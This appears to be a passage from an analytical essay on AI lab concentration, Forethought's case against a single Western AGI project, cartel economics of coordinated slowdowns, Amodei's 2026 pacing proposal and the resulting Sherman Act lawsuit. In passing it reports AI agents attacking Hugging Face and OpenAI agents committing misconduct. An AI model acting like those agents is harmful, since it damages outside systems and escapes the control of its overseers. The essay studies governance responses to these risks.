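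The research formula used earlier helps show that this disagreement depends on how secretive labs are, with more secrecy strengthening the case for pooling. With exponents of 0.5 for compute and 0.25 for labour, pooling the staff and chips of four equal labs gives 2.8 times the output of one lab. If separate labs kept all their discoveries secret, each would have to make every advance itself, so the pooled project would move the frontier 2.8 times as fast. If their discoveries spread immediately, the four separate labs would together advance four times as fast as one, as long as they did not duplicate each other's work. Real labs fall somewhere in between, because methods leak through papers and through staff who change jobs.

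Forethought expects a single Western project to reduce racing within the West, though teams inside it might still compete, and governments could also limit racing between separate labs through regulation. The project could either increase or reduce racing with China. A faster Western project might build a long lead and use some of it for safety work. But China might centralise its own development in response, or try to slow the West down, for example by blockading Taiwan. And if governments had created the project to beat China, they would find it politically hard to pause.

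A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would also be a more tempting target for theft. Concern about the concentration of power finally persuaded Forethought that centralisation is probably harmful. Without competitors, the project would have less reason to sell its best systems, and fewer outside experts could detect misconduct. Forethought was very unsure of this conclusion and thought that good design mattered more than the number of projects. For instance, a single project might do only pretraining and safety tests, then share models close to its best with many companies that adapt and sell them.

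Forethought did not think that rising costs would inevitably leave only one project. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, a second developer could share the market and still cover its costs. The West would still be far from having a single project if an incumbent hired one lab's staff, so the arguments about power apply only weakly to that case.

### Agreements to slow down

Labs can more easily agree to slow down together when there are few of them. In the textbook model of a cartel, n equal firms share a profit in every period, and a firm that breaks the agreement takes the whole profit once but gets nothing afterwards. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile only if a firm values the next period's profit at least (n − 1)/n as much as this period's. That fraction is a half for two firms, three-quarters for four and seven-eighths for eight. The condition is easier to meet if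 firms can detect cheating quickly, because a cheat then has less time to profit.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed on 12 September that AI developers coordinate the pace of their work. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable group of agents behaving like those that attacked Hugging Face could cause a catastrophe. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators inside each lab, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Training would continue, but companies would spend more time making models safe. The evaluators could also check whether a company was keeping its promises.

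Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly responded in agreement the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued. They allege that the companies made subscriptions less valuable by illegally agreeing to improve their products more slowly than competition would have required.

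*Buist v. Anthropic PBC* relies on section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade. The subscribers want triple damages and a court order. Amodei had written that the government would need to grant a narrow waiver for some safety conversations between labs. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one, and a colleague then confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint uses this sequence as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway. The complaint cites no internal documents and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

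The subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). But senior staff at several labs had signed a statement in July describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If they were right, allowing labs to slow down only on their own will produce little restraint. It is also unclear whether the alleged agreement slowed development. OpenAI's pause that month followed misconduct by its own agents, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released stronger models in November. Meta, which had become a serious competitor by then, is not a defendant.

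The request for a waiver drew suspicion. Hanley and Rao called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration compared it to digging a moat against competitors, though the article describes a much broader exemption than Amodei's narrow waiver. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

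Antitrust law may favour concentration in one respect, because two labs inside the same company can slow down together, while two separate labs that agree to do so risk a lawsuit. Regulators would probably examine a merger of leading labs closely, but license-and-hire deals have so far met little resistance in the United States. Legislation that bound every lab would avoid the antitrust risk. In November, Amodei proposed a law that would include speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

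### New labs founded by people who leave

Hiring by incumbents reduces the number of labs, but researchers who leave often start new ones, as Anthropic's founders did. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence, which had no product when it raised $1 billion in 2024, within about three months of its founding. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Other incumbents lose founders too, as Google did when Jeff Dean's group left for Discovery Loop. Investors fund these companies partly because an incumbent may later pay heavily for the team.

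New labs restore competition only if they become competitive quickly. The merger in the earlier example reduced the field's total success rate from 0.4 to 0.35 and lengthened the average wait from 2.5 to 2.86 years. If former staff start a lab that adds the missing 0.05 after two years, the wait falls to 2.68 years, which recovers half the lost time. If the new lab takes five years, the wait is still 2.80 years.

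Few new labs reach the frontier. Character.AI and Adept, both founded by former Google researchers, gave up building the largest models, and Thinking Machines lost co-founders to Meta. Some founders pursue other methods, as Yann LeCun does at AMI Labs. Their labs put less immediate pressure on the leaders but make the whole field less likely to get stuck on one approach.

Anthropic reached the frontier and became a competitor that OpenAI and Google had to respond to. Its founders wanted more caution, yet Amodei acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Each successful new lab also adds a company that has to join any agreement to slow down.
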